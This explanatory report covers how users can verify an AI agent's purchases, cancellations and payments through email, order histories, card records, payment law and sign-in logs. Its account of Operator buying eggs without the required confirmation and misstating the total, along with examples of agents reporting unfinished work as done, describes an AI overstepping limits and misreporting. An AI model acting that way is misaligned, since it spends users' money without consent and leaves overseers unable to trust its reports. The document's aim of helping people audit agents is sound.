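| What the sent folder holds | A copy of each message sent from Gmail | Wording, recipients and attachments, unless a setting prevents saving | A copy, unless the user has turned off saving and Apple keeps none |
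| Lag | Up to 30 seconds for undo; scheduled mail may go a few minutes late | 5 or 10 seconds for undo on Outlook.com, up to 120 seconds on a Mac, up to 2 hours under a rule in classic Outlook | No scheduled sending in the new Outlook for Windows or Outlook for Mac; other delays depend on the program |
| Retention after deletion | 30 days in the trash, or less if someone empties it | 30 days in Deleted Items, then 30 in Recoverable Items, unless an administrator or setting changes this | Set by Apple; if Outlook shows a "Trash" folder, it cannot recover mail after that folder is emptied |
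| Main gaps | Delivery and reading; mail sent through other services | Delivery and reading; replies filed elsewhere; programs that save no copy | Delivery and reading; copies that exist only on Apple's servers |

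## What do order and booking histories record?

A mailbox can also hold evidence of purchases, because most shops email a confirmation when they accept an order. But in early July 2026 Amazon began leaving product names out of many order emails, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Now Hides Product Names in Order Emails*. A subject line may now read "Your Beauty item is confirmed!", and the message often gives an order total and a link but no product name, quantity or item price. The category can also be confusing, as when one shopper's cleaner for dental retainers was called a "Beauty item".

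If an agent buys a kettle, such an email shows only that Amazon accepted an order for something in a broad category. The user has to open the order history to find out what the agent bought.

### What an entry contains

Amazon's order history page, "Your Orders", shows the seller's name and a delivery status such as "Arriving", "Out for delivery" or "Delivered", according to Amazon's *Tracking your package*. The seller's name is useful because outside companies also sell through Amazon, and an agent may have bought from one without mentioning it. Customers can also edit or cancel an order and get its invoice from this page, according to Amazon's *Support Options and Customer Service*.

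eBay's purchase history shows each listing's title, sale date, price and estimated delivery date, according to the how-to site Dummies. The title links to the listing, so the user can compare what the agent bought with the seller's description. eBay gives every purchase an order number. It also directs customers to the purchase history to pay, so an entry there doesn't necessarily mean the agent has paid.

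Instacart is a grocery delivery service whose workers, called shoppers, collect the items in a store. It also runs online shops for retailers, and its *After fulfillment* describes the order history in those shops. Each order shows which items the shopper found, replaced or refunded, and how much Instacart authorised or charged. A receipt can also show discounts, tax, the tip and the payment method.

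### Errors a card entry would miss

A card entry usually shows a merchant, a date and an amount. One description that Amazon lists for card statements, "AMZN Mktp US" followed by a code, identifies the charge only as an Amazon.com purchase.

If the user wanted a large kettle and the agent picked a half-litre one at the same $35 price, the charge would be identical, but the product title in the order history should reveal the mistake. If the agent bought a $34 kettle and accepted a $5 protection plan at checkout, the $39 total before tax would look like a kettle within the user's $40 limit, but an itemised order would show the plan. In both cases the agent could report "kettle ordered" and the card entry would agree, even though the order was wrong.

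A wrong address doesn't change the amount either, unless it affects delivery charges or tax. The user should check the address soon after the session, because Amazon doesn't allow changes to the delivery information on an invoice once the order ships (*Print an Invoice*). eBay tells buyers who need to change delivery details to contact the seller as soon as possible.

The user can find these errors in an order history only by comparing it with the original request. The shop has no record that the user wanted the larger kettle, so it lists the smaller one as an ordinary sale.

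### When an entry appears and how it changes

Amazon, eBay and Instacart do not say in their descriptions of order histories how soon a new order appears. Shops have to create an order before they can confirm it, so the delay is probably short, but nobody appears to have published measurements of it.

Some purchases appear in the order history long after the agent's session because the sale happens later. On eBay, a buyer can make a "Best Offer", which the seller may accept, decline or counter with a different price. A buyer can also set up automatic bidding in an auction, and eBay raises the bids as needed. An agent that does either has not yet bought anything, but the user may own the item days later.

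A fault can also make an order history unavailable. *Amazon down?* (Arora, 2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, Amazon users in several countries complained that they could not complete payments or view their order history. Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, recorded more than 1,400 complaints around midday. If an agent loses the payment page during such a fault, the user should wait for the history to return before asking the agent to try again.

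Entries also change after they appear. An Instacart order begins as a request, and the shopper may replace an item or fail to find it. Instacart settles the final charge shortly after delivery and emails a receipt, which can differ from the original estimate. If the agent reports that it ordered oat milk and the receipt shows soy milk, the shopper may have made the substitution. The item's status in the order details should show whether that happened. Customers can also change the tip after delivery, so a different total does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. According to Instacart, they have up to three days after delivery to report wrong or missing items.

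A status of "Delivered" can be wrong, because carriers sometimes scan packages as delivered before they arrive. Amazon's *Find a Missing Package that Shows as Delivered* advises customers to wait 48 hours. The earlier status is the relevant one for checking the agent's claim, because the agent's job ended when the shop accepted the right order.

### Orders in a different list

A real order can be missing from the order history the user opens. Amazon's *Order History* tells customers who cannot find an order to check whether they placed it on another account, including one they once shared. If the browser on a family computer is signed in to a spouse's account, an order the agent places for the user could end up in the spouse's history. People make the same mistake, and Amazon Pay's *Unauthorized charges* suggests that an unexplained charge may come from someone who used the same device and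 unintentionally paid with a stored card through their own Amazon account.

Amazon also spreads a customer's purchases over several lists. It keeps Kindle books and other digital purchases under "Your Digital Orders", and Prime payments on a membership page. Amazon Pay, which lets customers pay other shops with the details stored in their Amazon accounts, has its own history. If the agent buys the kettle from a small shop through Amazon Pay, the user should look there and in the shop's own records. An order's status may also differ between pages. In 2024, Amazon Payments' *Viewing orders and transactions* explained that an order marked "Open" on one page could be marked "Charge Pending" or "Completed" on another.

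Guest checkout, or buying without an account, leaves even less to find. eBay allows it for fixed-price items under $2,000 (*Buying as a guest*). The buyer needs the confirmation email to see the order, although eBay can send a new link. Guest purchases stay separate from any account the buyer opens later. If an agent checks out as a guest and mistypes the email address, the user could therefore have no order history entry or confirmation email, and only a card charge as evidence of the purchase.

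Instacart's history lists orders from only one shop's site, so a user who asks an agent to order groceries from whichever store is cheapest may have to look in several places.

Customers can also hide entries in some histories. According to Amazon's *Archive an Order*, archiving takes an order out of the default view without deleting it or removing it from search. Agarwal (2025) reported that Amazon removed the button for archiving orders in 2025, and Amazon's *Archived Orders* now explains only how to find orders archived earlier. The British site still described archiving in November 2025.

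eBay users can hide purchases and bring them back by choosing "Show hidden", according to a reply in *Past orders*, a 2026 thread on eBay's British forum. Another forum reply, in *cannot view purchase history*, describes a default view of only the last 60 days. It adds that a purchase may be missing if the buyer received a refund or eBay removed the listing. These are users' answers and not eBay's own statements, but they give good reason to widen the date range and show hidden orders before deciding that the agent bought nothing.

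### What order histories leave out

An order history lists purchases but records little of the work that led to them. eBay keeps the shopping basket, watch list and recently viewed items on separate pages, which can help explain a missing order. If the item is still in the basket, the agent probably stopped before the final confirmation, as agents did in many of the failed ClawBench runs.

Order and booking histories may not record failed attempts. If an agent's payment fails twice and then succeeds, the history may show a single ordinary purchase. The agent's trace is the better source for the two failures, which could matter if the bank has temporarily reserved money for them.

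The order history also omits the products the agent rejected. Amazon's *Manage Your Personal Information* lists browsing history separately from order history, and customers must request their search history, according to Amazon's *Request your personal information*. These records might support an agent's claim that it looked at six kettles, but they would not show why it chose one or whether it noticed that a cheaper one had better reviews. The agent's own explanation is usually the only evidence of its reasons.

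### Travel bookings

When an agent books a flight through a travel website, the website lists the booking in the user's account and the airline keeps a reservation. The website's entry is evidence of what the agent bought there, but the airline's reservation is better evidence that the traveller has a seat, because the airline decides who boards. Travellers can usually open the reservation on the airline's site with a booking reference and surname.

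Details matter more in a travel booking than in an order for a kettle. A card entry for a flight would look normal even if the agent had chosen the wrong month, misspelt the passenger's name or accepted a non-refundable fare. Some hotels let guests pay on arrival, so there may be no card entry. The booking record is then the main evidence, and the hotel can confirm that it has received the reservation.

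### Why cancellations are harder to confirm

When an agent buys something, the shop creates a new entry, but when the agent cancels a subscription, the service may only change the status of an existing one. The other evidence of a cancellation is that the user is not charged again, which may take a long time to confirm.

Amazon's *Unknown Charges* directs customers to a page called "Your Memberships and Subscriptions" to review or cancel services such as Prime and Kindle Unlimited. After the session, a user can check the subscription's status there. The user has to read it carefully, because an agent might have paused the subscription or accepted a cheaper plan instead of cancelling. Many services also keep working until the end of the paid period, so the agent may have cancelled correctly even if the films still play the next day.

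A missing charge is no evidence that a subscription was cancelled until the next charge is due, because before then no charge would appear either way. After that date it can be strong evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 per cent of cancelled subscriptions produce no charge on the due date, and that 5 per cent of active ones also produce none because a card has expired or the billing is late. A missing charge is then about 20 times as likely (0.99 ÷ 0.05) if the subscription is cancelled as if it is active.

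Amazon bills Prime monthly or annually. If an agent tries to cancel an annual membership one month after a payment, the user has to wait eleven months to see whether another charge arrives. If one does, the user learns that the cancellation failed only after paying. Earlier evidence is better, such as an end date on the account page or a cancellation email from the service.

The user also has to check the right charge. A Prime Video add-on is an extra subscription that the customer buys through Amazon. Amazon's *Unknown Charges on Prime Video* says that charges for Prime and for an add-on may fall on different dates, even if the customer started both free trials together, so a missing Prime charge is not evidence that the agent cancelled the add-on. An agent that looks on the streaming company's own website and finds no subscription might also report that the subscription has already ended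 while Amazon continues to bill for it.

On eBay, a buyer can only request a cancellation, and the seller may decline it, so an agent that reports "order cancelled" after submitting the request is reporting too early. Instacart keeps cancelled orders in the order history, where the user can check them. Amazon warns that a bank may still show an authorisation for an order the customer cancelled before it shipped, so a pending card entry doesn't prove that the cancellation failed.

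### How long the entries last and how the services compare

eBay's purchase history covers the past seven years. Steiner (2026), in *How Far Back Does Your eBay Shopping History Go?*, describes a buyer who spent an hour on the phone trying to trace a piece of art bought in about 2008 or 2009. An eBay moderator could only suggest a request for older data, without guaranteeing a result. One reader commented that his own purchases were visible back to 2017, so some accounts may show more than seven years.

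Amazon does not state how long it keeps order histories. Its *Print an Invoice* page for British customers says that tax invoices may be available for orders dispatched since 1 July 2013, which suggests that entries can last more than a decade. That is long enough to check an agent's recent work, though how long entries last can matter for a warranty or tax claim years later.

Customers can usually get a file of their orders by requesting their personal data. Tiller, a company that sells budgeting spreadsheets, reports in *How to Download Your Amazon Order History Report* that Amazon often supplies the file within a few hours, although Amazon warns that it may take days or weeks. In *Requesting your personal data*, eBay promises a report within a few days.

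None of the services in the table publishes the share of real orders that appear in its history, so the completeness column gives each list's scope and known gaps.

| Service | Completeness | Lag | Retention | Access and export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon orders | Share not stated; one account, with digital and Amazon Pay orders listed elsewhere | Not stated for new orders; invoice available once the order ships | Not stated | Account holder; file through a data request |
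| eBay purchases | Share not stated; guest purchases separate, and users report gaps after refunds | Not stated | 7 years | Account holder; guests through an emailed link; file through a data request |
| Instacart's retailer sites | Share not stated; one shop's site, including cancelled orders | Not stated for new orders; final receipt shortly after delivery | Not stated | Account holder; receipt by email; export of the history not stated |
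| Amazon subscriptions | Share not stated; memberships and past invoices, with no stated list of cancellation attempts | Not stated | Not stated | Account holder; Prime receipts downloadable on a computer |

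## What do bank and card records show, and how soon?

Many card companies send an alert to the customer's phone within minutes of a purchase, so the user may learn of it before opening any order history. The charge is provisional at first, and the amount and the shop's name can change over the next few days.

### From checkout to statement

A card payment usually involves four companies: the shop, the processor that handles its payments, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the issuer, which is the bank that gave the customer the card. The customer sees only the issuer's records.

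Suppose the agent orders a $39 kettle on Monday evening. When it clicks "Place order", the shop's payment processor sends the card details and the amount through the card network to the issuer, which approves or declines the request within seconds. This step, called authorisation, moves no money. If the issuer approves, it reserves $39 of the customer's credit limit or bank balance and shows a pending entry in its app. Purchase alerts usually go out at this point.

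The next step is clearing, in which the shop claims the money by sending the final amount through the network, often in a batch with the day's other sales. Many online shops wait until the goods ship, so the payment for a kettle that leaves the warehouse on Thursday may not clear until Thursday night. The issuer then posts the payment by replacing the pending entry with a permanent one. If the payment posts the day after the monthly statement closes, it won't appear on a statement for about a month.

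| Stage | What the cardholder sees | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | An alert, if the customer has switched alerts on | Seconds to minutes after checkout |
| Pending entry | A provisional amount and shop name in the app | Appears within minutes; often lasts a few days, and up to about a month for some hotels and car hire |
| Clearing | Usually nothing | The same day, or when the goods ship |
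| Posting | A permanent entry with the final amount | About one to three business days after clearing |
| Statement | A list of the month's posted payments | Up to about a month after posting |

These are typical times, not guarantees, and issuers differ.

A pending entry is good evidence that the shop requested the money and the issuer approved it, but weaker evidence that the shop accepted the order. If a checkout page fails after authorisation and the agent tries again, the user may see two pending entries of $39 and only one order. The shop usually collects only one of the payments, and the other entry disappears. The user should check the order history for a duplicate order at once, but should normally wait for the second payment to post before disputing it.

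A pending entry of a dollar or less may mean only that the agent saved a card on a shop's site. Some shops check a new card by asking the issuer to approve a small amount.

Refunds are slower to confirm. If the agent cancels an order before the shop has claimed the money, the pending entry disappears and no refund shows. If it cancels after the charge has posted, the shop has to send a separate credit, which may take a week or more to reach the account. An agent that reports "refund issued" an hour after the session may be right, but the card record cannot yet confirm it.

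### Amounts that don't match

Some sellers, such as petrol stations, hotels, car-hire firms and grocery services, don't know the final price at checkout, so they may reserve an estimated amount, called a hold, and charge the actual amount later. Suppose an agent reports a grocery order of $60. The service might reserve $70, to allow for substitutions and items sold by weight, and then charge $57.20. Neither card entry matches the report, although nothing has gone wrong.

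If the issuer doesn't match a hold to the final charge, the hold can remain after the sale, and the customer may seem to have paid twice for a few days. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would tighten the rules on holds. Under the text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, a bank could reserve money only if the payer had agreed to the exact amount of the hold. The seller would have to give the exact price immediately after delivery, and the bank would then have to release the hold immediately. At an online checkout, an agent, rather than the payer, might click to accept the amount.

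Orders that ship in parts cause a different mismatch. If a $39 kettle and a $51 toaster leave separate warehouses, a shop that charges on shipment will charge the card twice, and neither charge will equal the $90 total in the agent's report. The user has to add the entries together or look in the order history for the charge on each parcel. Some sellers instead combine several small purchases into one charge, as Apple may do with apps and subscriptions.

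The amount of a foreign-currency purchase can also change between the pending entry and the posted one, because the exchange rate may move and the issuer may add a fee.

### Names that don't match, and items that don't appear

The shop's name on a card entry comes from a short text field, typically 22 or 25 characters long, which the shop or its processor fills in. It may be a parent company's name instead of the one on the website, and it may begin with the processor's mark, such as "SQ *" for Square or "PAYPAL *" for PayPal. Some banking apps replace the text with a tidier name and a logo, which can be wrong. An unfamiliar name is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent bought something else, and comparing the amount and date with recent orders can help identify the purchase.

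On marketplaces, the entry often names the marketplace and not the seller, as "AMZN Mktp US" does.

In the United States, Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, requires a credit card statement to give the seller's name, a location, the date and the amount. It requires a description of the goods only when the card issuer and the seller are the same company or related, as with some store cards. In the EU, the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would require banks to give the payee's trade name, and its legal name if that is different and the bank has it.

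Card records lack item detail mainly because issuers don't need it to approve a payment. They need to know the card, the amount and the merchant, and the network's messages carry little more. Card networks have formats for itemised data, but sellers use them mostly for purchases on business and government cards.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, a card alert revealed that Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked in its own web browser, had made a purchase without permission. Geoffrey Fowler was testing a preview of the agent for his Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025).

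Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to do the search. He didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved with those services, which Operator could now use.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead. He then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert on his phone from his credit card app for a purchase just made on Instacart.

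The eggs cost $13.19, but the total was $31.43. Operator had added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, and Instacart charged $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag. According to OpenAI, Operator was supposed to ask the user to confirm any purchase, but it had not asked. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was working on stricter confirmation requirements. *Incident 1028*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, dates the purchase to 7 February and relies only on Fowler's column.

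Within minutes, the alert showed Fowler, on a device that Operator did not control, that someone had used his card at Instacart. This was enough to correct his assumption that Operator was only searching.

Fowler first wanted to know what had happened and how to stop it, and he worried that Operator might buy more. The alert didn't include either answer or identify the buyer. Newer payment credentials can mark a payment as an agent's, but a card saved on a shopping site does not. Fowler could attribute the purchase to Operator because he had just left it working in that account.

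Operator reported the purchase in its own interface but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees, but that doesn't quite fit the published figures. The reported total is $6.49 more than the price of the eggs, and no combination of the listed fees adds up to $6.49. Operator may have read an earlier estimate or added the figures wrongly. A user who looked for an Instacart charge without comparing amounts would have accepted the report.

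Fowler caught a similar mistake in another task. Operator said it had found an internet plan for $13 a month, but he checked its browser window and saw that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. The agent hadn't bought anything, so no bank or card record could have exposed the error.

A European bank might have stopped the purchase. EU and UK rules often require the customer to approve an online payment with two forms of identification, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint in the bank's app. The approval screen must show the amount and the payee, so the user can check the payment on a device the agent doesn't control. Some payments are exempt, including many online payments of up to €30. Under the PSR text, a payer who has not acted fraudulently would bear no loss from an unauthorised payment that used such an exemption.

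### Who reads alerts and statements?

Fowler's alert reached him because he had the app on his phone and looked at it. Issuers usually let customers choose which payments trigger an alert, and many set a minimum amount. With a $50 minimum, Fowler would have learned of the eggs only from Operator's interface, the card app or the delivery. US rules require banks to send statements but not instant alerts for each purchase, so the fastest record is often optional.

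Research on attention to bank information suggests that prompting customers works better than sending them a document. *Message Received?* (Hunt, Kelly and Garavito, 2015), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined the effects of annual account summaries, text alerts and mobile banking apps on bank customers. The summaries had no detectable effect on overdraft charges, but customers who signed up for both text alerts and an app cut their unarranged overdraft charges by 24 per cent.

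Customers may also check their accounts less often when the news is bad. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) used data from a personal finance app in Iceland and found that people logged in more around payday and less when they were overdrawn.

Both studies are indirect evidence. Hunt and colleagues measured charges, and Olafsson and Pagel measured logins. Neither study counted the alerts people opened or the statement lines they checked, so neither gives the probability that a user would notice one unfamiliar $31 payment. An alert during the agent's session is probably more likely to be noticed than a line on a statement weeks later. But if an agent shops for the user every day, an alert for a purchase it shouldn't have made will look like all the others.

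### Transfers

Paying a landlord by bank transfer takes fewer steps than paying by card, because the user's bank sends a fixed amount and no shop has to claim it later. Transfers can also be much faster. Instant euro payments take up to ten seconds, and most payments through the UK's Faster Payments system arrive almost immediately. In the United States, FedNow and RTP payments arrive within seconds, while a standard transfer through the older ACH network often takes one or two business days.

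The speed helps a user confirm the payment, but it removes the delay that a pending card entry provides. A card user who sees an alert may still be able to cancel the order before the shop ships it. Under the PSR text, as under current EU law, a payer generally cannot withdraw a transfer once the bank has received the payment order, but can stop one scheduled for a later date until the end of the business day before that date.

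As with scheduled emails, an agent may report that it has paid the rent when it has only scheduled the payment for Friday. The user can check by looking for a completed payment rather than an entry under "upcoming".

A bank can also hold back a transfer that the agent has submitted correctly. The PSR text would require banks to suspend a payment if they have objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and normally to notify the payer without undue delay. A bank that refused an instant transfer would have to give notice within ten seconds of receiving the order. Some agents or shops may use a payment initiation service, a company that starts a transfer from the customer's bank account. Such a company must confirm immediately that it has placed the order with the bank, but this does not confirm that the bank has carried it out.

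The payee's name and the reference on a transfer also need care, because the payer may have typed them, just as an agent writes the wording of an email that the service stores. Banks send money to an account number, so if the agent types "October rent" but enters the wrong account number, the bank's record may read "October rent" even though the money has gone to a stranger.

A name check reduces this risk by comparing the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), and banks in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027. The check takes place before the payment, so if an agent clicks past a warning that the names don't match, the account entry may look ordinary, and the agent's trace may be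 the user's only evidence of the warning.

Spending limits produce another useful record. Under the PSR text, customers could set a maximum for transfers. If someone asked online to raise the limit, the bank would have to notify the customer immediately, and the increase would take effect only after four hours, unless the customer had changed or removed the delay. A user who received that notice during an agent's session would have time to act before the larger transfer could go through.

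### PayPal and other payment apps

A payment app adds another company with its own list of payments. How much the bank's records show depends on the type of app. The Council's text distinguishes digital wallets that only hold a stand-in for a card from "staged wallets", which are funded in one stage and pay the seller in another. Apple Pay generally works the first way, so a purchase appears on the card account under the shop's name.

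PayPal is closer to the second type. It pays the seller and collects the money from the user's PayPal balance, bank account or card. If the agent pays from the balance, the user's bank has no entry. If the money comes from the bank account, the bank's entry may name only PayPal. A card entry usually adds a shortened version of the seller's name after "PAYPAL *".

The user should therefore check PayPal's activity page to see whom the agent paid, and the bank entry to confirm that the money left the account. The two entries may have different dates, since PayPal can pay the seller immediately and receive the money from the bank days later. If the agent agreed to automatic payments for a subscription, no payment appears until the first charge, but the permission should be listed in PayPal's settings.

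### How long the user has to report an error

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards, electronic transfers and accounts with payment apps that hold customers' money, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. For a bank account, Regulation E requires a statement for every month with an electronic transfer, showing the amount, date and type of each transfer and the name of any third party. Credit card issuers send statements each billing cycle, at least 21 days before payment is due.

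In both cases, the user generally has to report an error within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it. If an agent's payment posts on 3 March and the bank sends the statement on 31 March, the bank must receive the report by 30 May. Congress set the 60-day periods by statute, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the two regulations, cannot shorten them on its own.

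A debit card user who learns that a card has been lost or stolen has two business days to tell the bank. After that, the user's maximum loss generally rises from $50 to $500. A user who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement can be liable for all the later ones that a prompt report would have prevented. For credit cards, the user's maximum liability for unauthorised use is $50.

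| Rules | Payments covered | Time to report an error | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (US) | Debit cards, electronic transfers, payment-app balances | 60 days from the first statement that shows it | In force |
| Regulation Z (US) | Credit cards | 60 days from the first statement that shows it, in writing | In force |
| PSD2 (EU) | Cards, transfers, direct debits | Without undue delay, at most 13 months after the debit | In force until the PSR applies |
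| PSR (EU) | Cards, transfers, direct debits | Without undue delay, at most 18 months after the debit | Awaiting Parliament's vote |
| Payment Services Regulations 2017 (UK) | Cards, transfers, direct debits | Without undue delay, at most 13 months after the debit | In force |

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and the UK regulations that implemented it before Brexit already require banks to inform customers about each payment. Customers can ask for this information at least once a month free of charge. The EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would keep that rule and lift the time limit for reporting errors if the bank had failed to make the information available.

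The Council's text distinguishes between actively sending the information and making it available on request, for instance in an online mailbox. A bank can therefore meet its duty by posting a statement that the customer has to log in to read. The law ensures that the record exists and that the customer can get it, but the time for reporting an error can run out even if the customer never opens it.

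The PSR is close to adoption. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the regulation by 45 votes to two, and that the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so between November 2028 and January 2029 if the EU publishes it in early 2027. It will not bind the UK.

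### Is an agent's mistake an error?

The deadlines help only if the user can dispute the agent's mistake. Under Regulation Z, billing errors include charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the agent picked the half-litre kettle when the user wanted a larger one, the shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the user would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

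An unrequested purchase is harder to classify. Under both US regulations, a payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no authority and the customer received no benefit. Regulation E also generally doesn't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Fowler gave Operator access to his Instacart account, and the eggs arrived at his door. A card issuer could use both facts against a claim. The regulations refer to a "person", and how that word applies to a software agent is unsettled.

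EU law puts customers in a stronger position on evidence, because the bank has to prove that a customer authorised a payment if the customer denies it. Under both PSD2 and the PSR text, a record that the payment passed the bank's identity checks is not necessarily enough. The PSR text would also require the bank to invite the customer to describe what led up to the payment, and an agent's trace could help the customer do that. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it has a justified suspicion of fraud or gross negligence.

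A separate EU right may fit some agent purchases better. If a payer agrees to a card payment without a fixed amount, and the seller charges more than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer can ask the bank for a refund. The payer must ask within eight weeks of the debit, a much shorter limit than the one for unauthorised payments. This could apply to a grocery order that ends up far above its estimate, but not to the eggs if the checkout showed the full price.

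### Letting other software read the bank's records

A user with accounts at several banks might prefer to have a program collect the entries and compare them with the agent's report. The program would depend on open banking, which lets customers give outside companies access to their account data. PSD2 already gives authorised companies this access for free, and the PSR would keep it free. The PSR would also require banks to give these companies the same account data that customers see in the bank's own app or website. Banks would have to offer a page where customers can view and withdraw the permissions they have given, so a user could check whether an agent had granted access to another company.

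The American position is less certain. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act that required banks to share account data with companies the customer had authorised, generally without charging a fee. Banks challenged the rule in court, and in August 2025 the CFPB announced that it would reconsider the rule. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026) lists the questions the CFPB reopened, including whether banks may charge fees and who may act as a customer's authorised representative. The answer on representatives could affect whether an agent, or the company behind it, can request the data.

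The CFPB sent its new open-banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without publishing the text. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the rules about fees. On 1 September, *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo* (Ward, 2026) still described the proposal as forthcoming. American users can read the entries in their bank's own app, but a program's access to them depends largely on agreements between the bank and the companies that collect the data.

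## How reliable are account activity pages and sign-in logs?

Mailboxes, order histories and bank accounts each record one kind of action. Many services also keep a more general record of when and on which device someone signed in to an account. Google shows customers the phones and computers that have recently used their accounts, and LinkedIn lists the places where someone is still signed in. Researchers call these pages and sign-in notices account security interfaces.

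Services created account activity pages and sign-in logs to help people notice intruders. These records could also help a user check on an agent, since the service writes them and they cover the whole account. How useful they are for this depends on how many sign-ins they omit and how much a sign-in record shows about what happened afterwards.

### Research with survivors of abuse

Research on these pages grew out of work with people whose partners or former partners were getting into their accounts. In *Account Security Interfaces*, Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) searched 220 transcripts from a New York clinic that gives technical help to survivors of intimate partner violence, and analysed 28 in which a consultant and a client went through an account's security pages together.

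The entries were sometimes clear. One client recognised an abuser's phone because the list placed it in his home country. More often, clients and consultants struggled to interpret them. One client asked how a phone that was switched off in a box could still be logged in. Another worried about a second Mac on a Google list, and the consultant explained that two browsers on one computer can appear as two devices.

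Daffalla and colleagues also tested Google, Facebook, Apple and WhatsApp, and found that sign-ins could disappear from the record. WhatsApp removed a linked device's entry when the device logged out. Facebook removed ended sessions from two of its lists and kept them only in "Logins and logouts", which showed just the time and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. If an agent signs out when it finishes, a list that drops ended sessions may therefore show no trace of it by the time the user looks.

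### Seven types of notice and log

Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues extended this work to 100 popular websites in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure* (2026). They found 200 notices and logs on 71 of the sites and sorted them into seven types.

| Type | What it contains | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Security notification | A message about a security event, such as a sign-in on a new device | 30 |
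| Verification notification | A message with a code or link for approving a sign-in, plus details of the attempt | 8 |
| Security log | Sign-ins and changes to passwords, recovery details or other security settings | 34 |
| Activity log | Other use of the account, such as searches or purchases | 58 |
| Device log | Devices that have used the account | 29 |
| Session log | Periods between signing in and signing out | 31 |
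| Audit log | Security events and other changes together, often for several users | 10 |

Activity logs, the most common type, include the order histories described earlier. Audit logs mainly serve developers and organisations.

One laptop can have several sessions, for instance in different browsers, but some services don't clearly distinguish sessions from devices. X, formerly Twitter, describes sessions as the devices a customer has used. A user who assumes each entry is a separate device may conclude that three computers had accessed the account when the agent had in fact signed in three times on one.

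### A test with five known sign-ins

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the logs by signing in a known number of times and checking the entries. They took the sites from a May 2024 popularity ranking, created an account on each and spent up to 30 minutes looking for logs. On each of the 71 sites that had any notices or logs, they opened three sessions on a computer standing in for the account holder's and two on another standing in for an intruder's. Two of the five sessions were still open when they read the logs. The tests ran from May 2024 to July 2025.

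The other 29 sites, including Booking.com, Spotify and TikTok, showed users no record of access. Six more had logs that stayed empty after the five sign-ins, and four gave only dates and times. On these 39 sites, users had too little information to tell whether a second device had used the account.

Where logs did have entries, the number was often wrong.

| Log | Sessions it should have shown | Entries it showed |
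|---|---|---|
| Meta's "Account login activity", for Facebook | 5 | 5 |
| Facebook's "Logins and Logouts" | 5 | 0 |
| Unity's session log | 5 | 1 |
| X's list of active sessions | 2 | 3 |
| Weebly's "Login History" | 5 | 10 |
| Slack's security log | 5 | 20 |

The gap in Microsoft's log is especially relevant to agents because many people use Outlook. Eight Microsoft sites, including Outlook, Office and Bing, share one sign-in and a log called "Recent Activity". In the tests, the log recorded an entry when the researchers opened the account-management pages, but not when they signed in to any of the eight sites. If an agent had signed in to Outlook to email the landlord, the log might have had no entry for it, even though the message was in the Sent folder.

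Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the logs' problems come from a mixture of programming errors and services' own rules about what to log. Services often don't explain those rules. For example, Amazon did not explain which devices its device log covers, and the log stayed empty during the test.

Missing and surplus entries can both mislead someone who is checking an agent. If Unity's log always showed only one sign-in in five, a missing entry would be almost no evidence that the agent had stayed out of the account. On Slack, five sign-ins produced 20 entries, so a user who counted them might suspect 15 sign-ins that never happened.

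The logs can also be hard to find. Reaching one took an average of 3.34 clicks from a site's landing page, and up to six on Google, Facebook and Instagram. eBay keeps its purchase list and a page called "Activity log" in different parts of its menus. The researchers didn't notice a log in Gmail until they had finished the tests. A small "Details" link at the bottom of the page opens it and shows a list of recent access.

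The survey covered 100 websites, only four of them shops, and no phone apps. The researchers excluded sites that required a payment card or an identity number to open an account, which probably ruled out most banks. They used new accounts, and services may treat an account with years of history differently. They did little beyond signing in, scrolling and clicking, so the survey does not measure how completely activity logs record purchases or messages.

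Services may have fixed some of the faults since then. The researchers reported 232 issues to the companies in 2025, but most of the companies that replied classified the reports as not applicable or out of scope.

The test also used a fresh sign-in for every session. An agent that works in a session the user has already opened, as Claude in Chrome does, may not add an entry even to a log that records every sign-in.

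### Device details and times

Of the 61 sites that gave some detail of the location or device behind a sign-in, Bhattacharya and colleagues could make 41 show misleading details. One reason is that a service can record the time from its own clock but learns about a device largely from the device itself. Browsers also block websites from reading fixed identifiers such as serial numbers. Apple can include serial numbers in its device lists because it makes the devices and their operating systems, and the researchers could not falsify those numbers.

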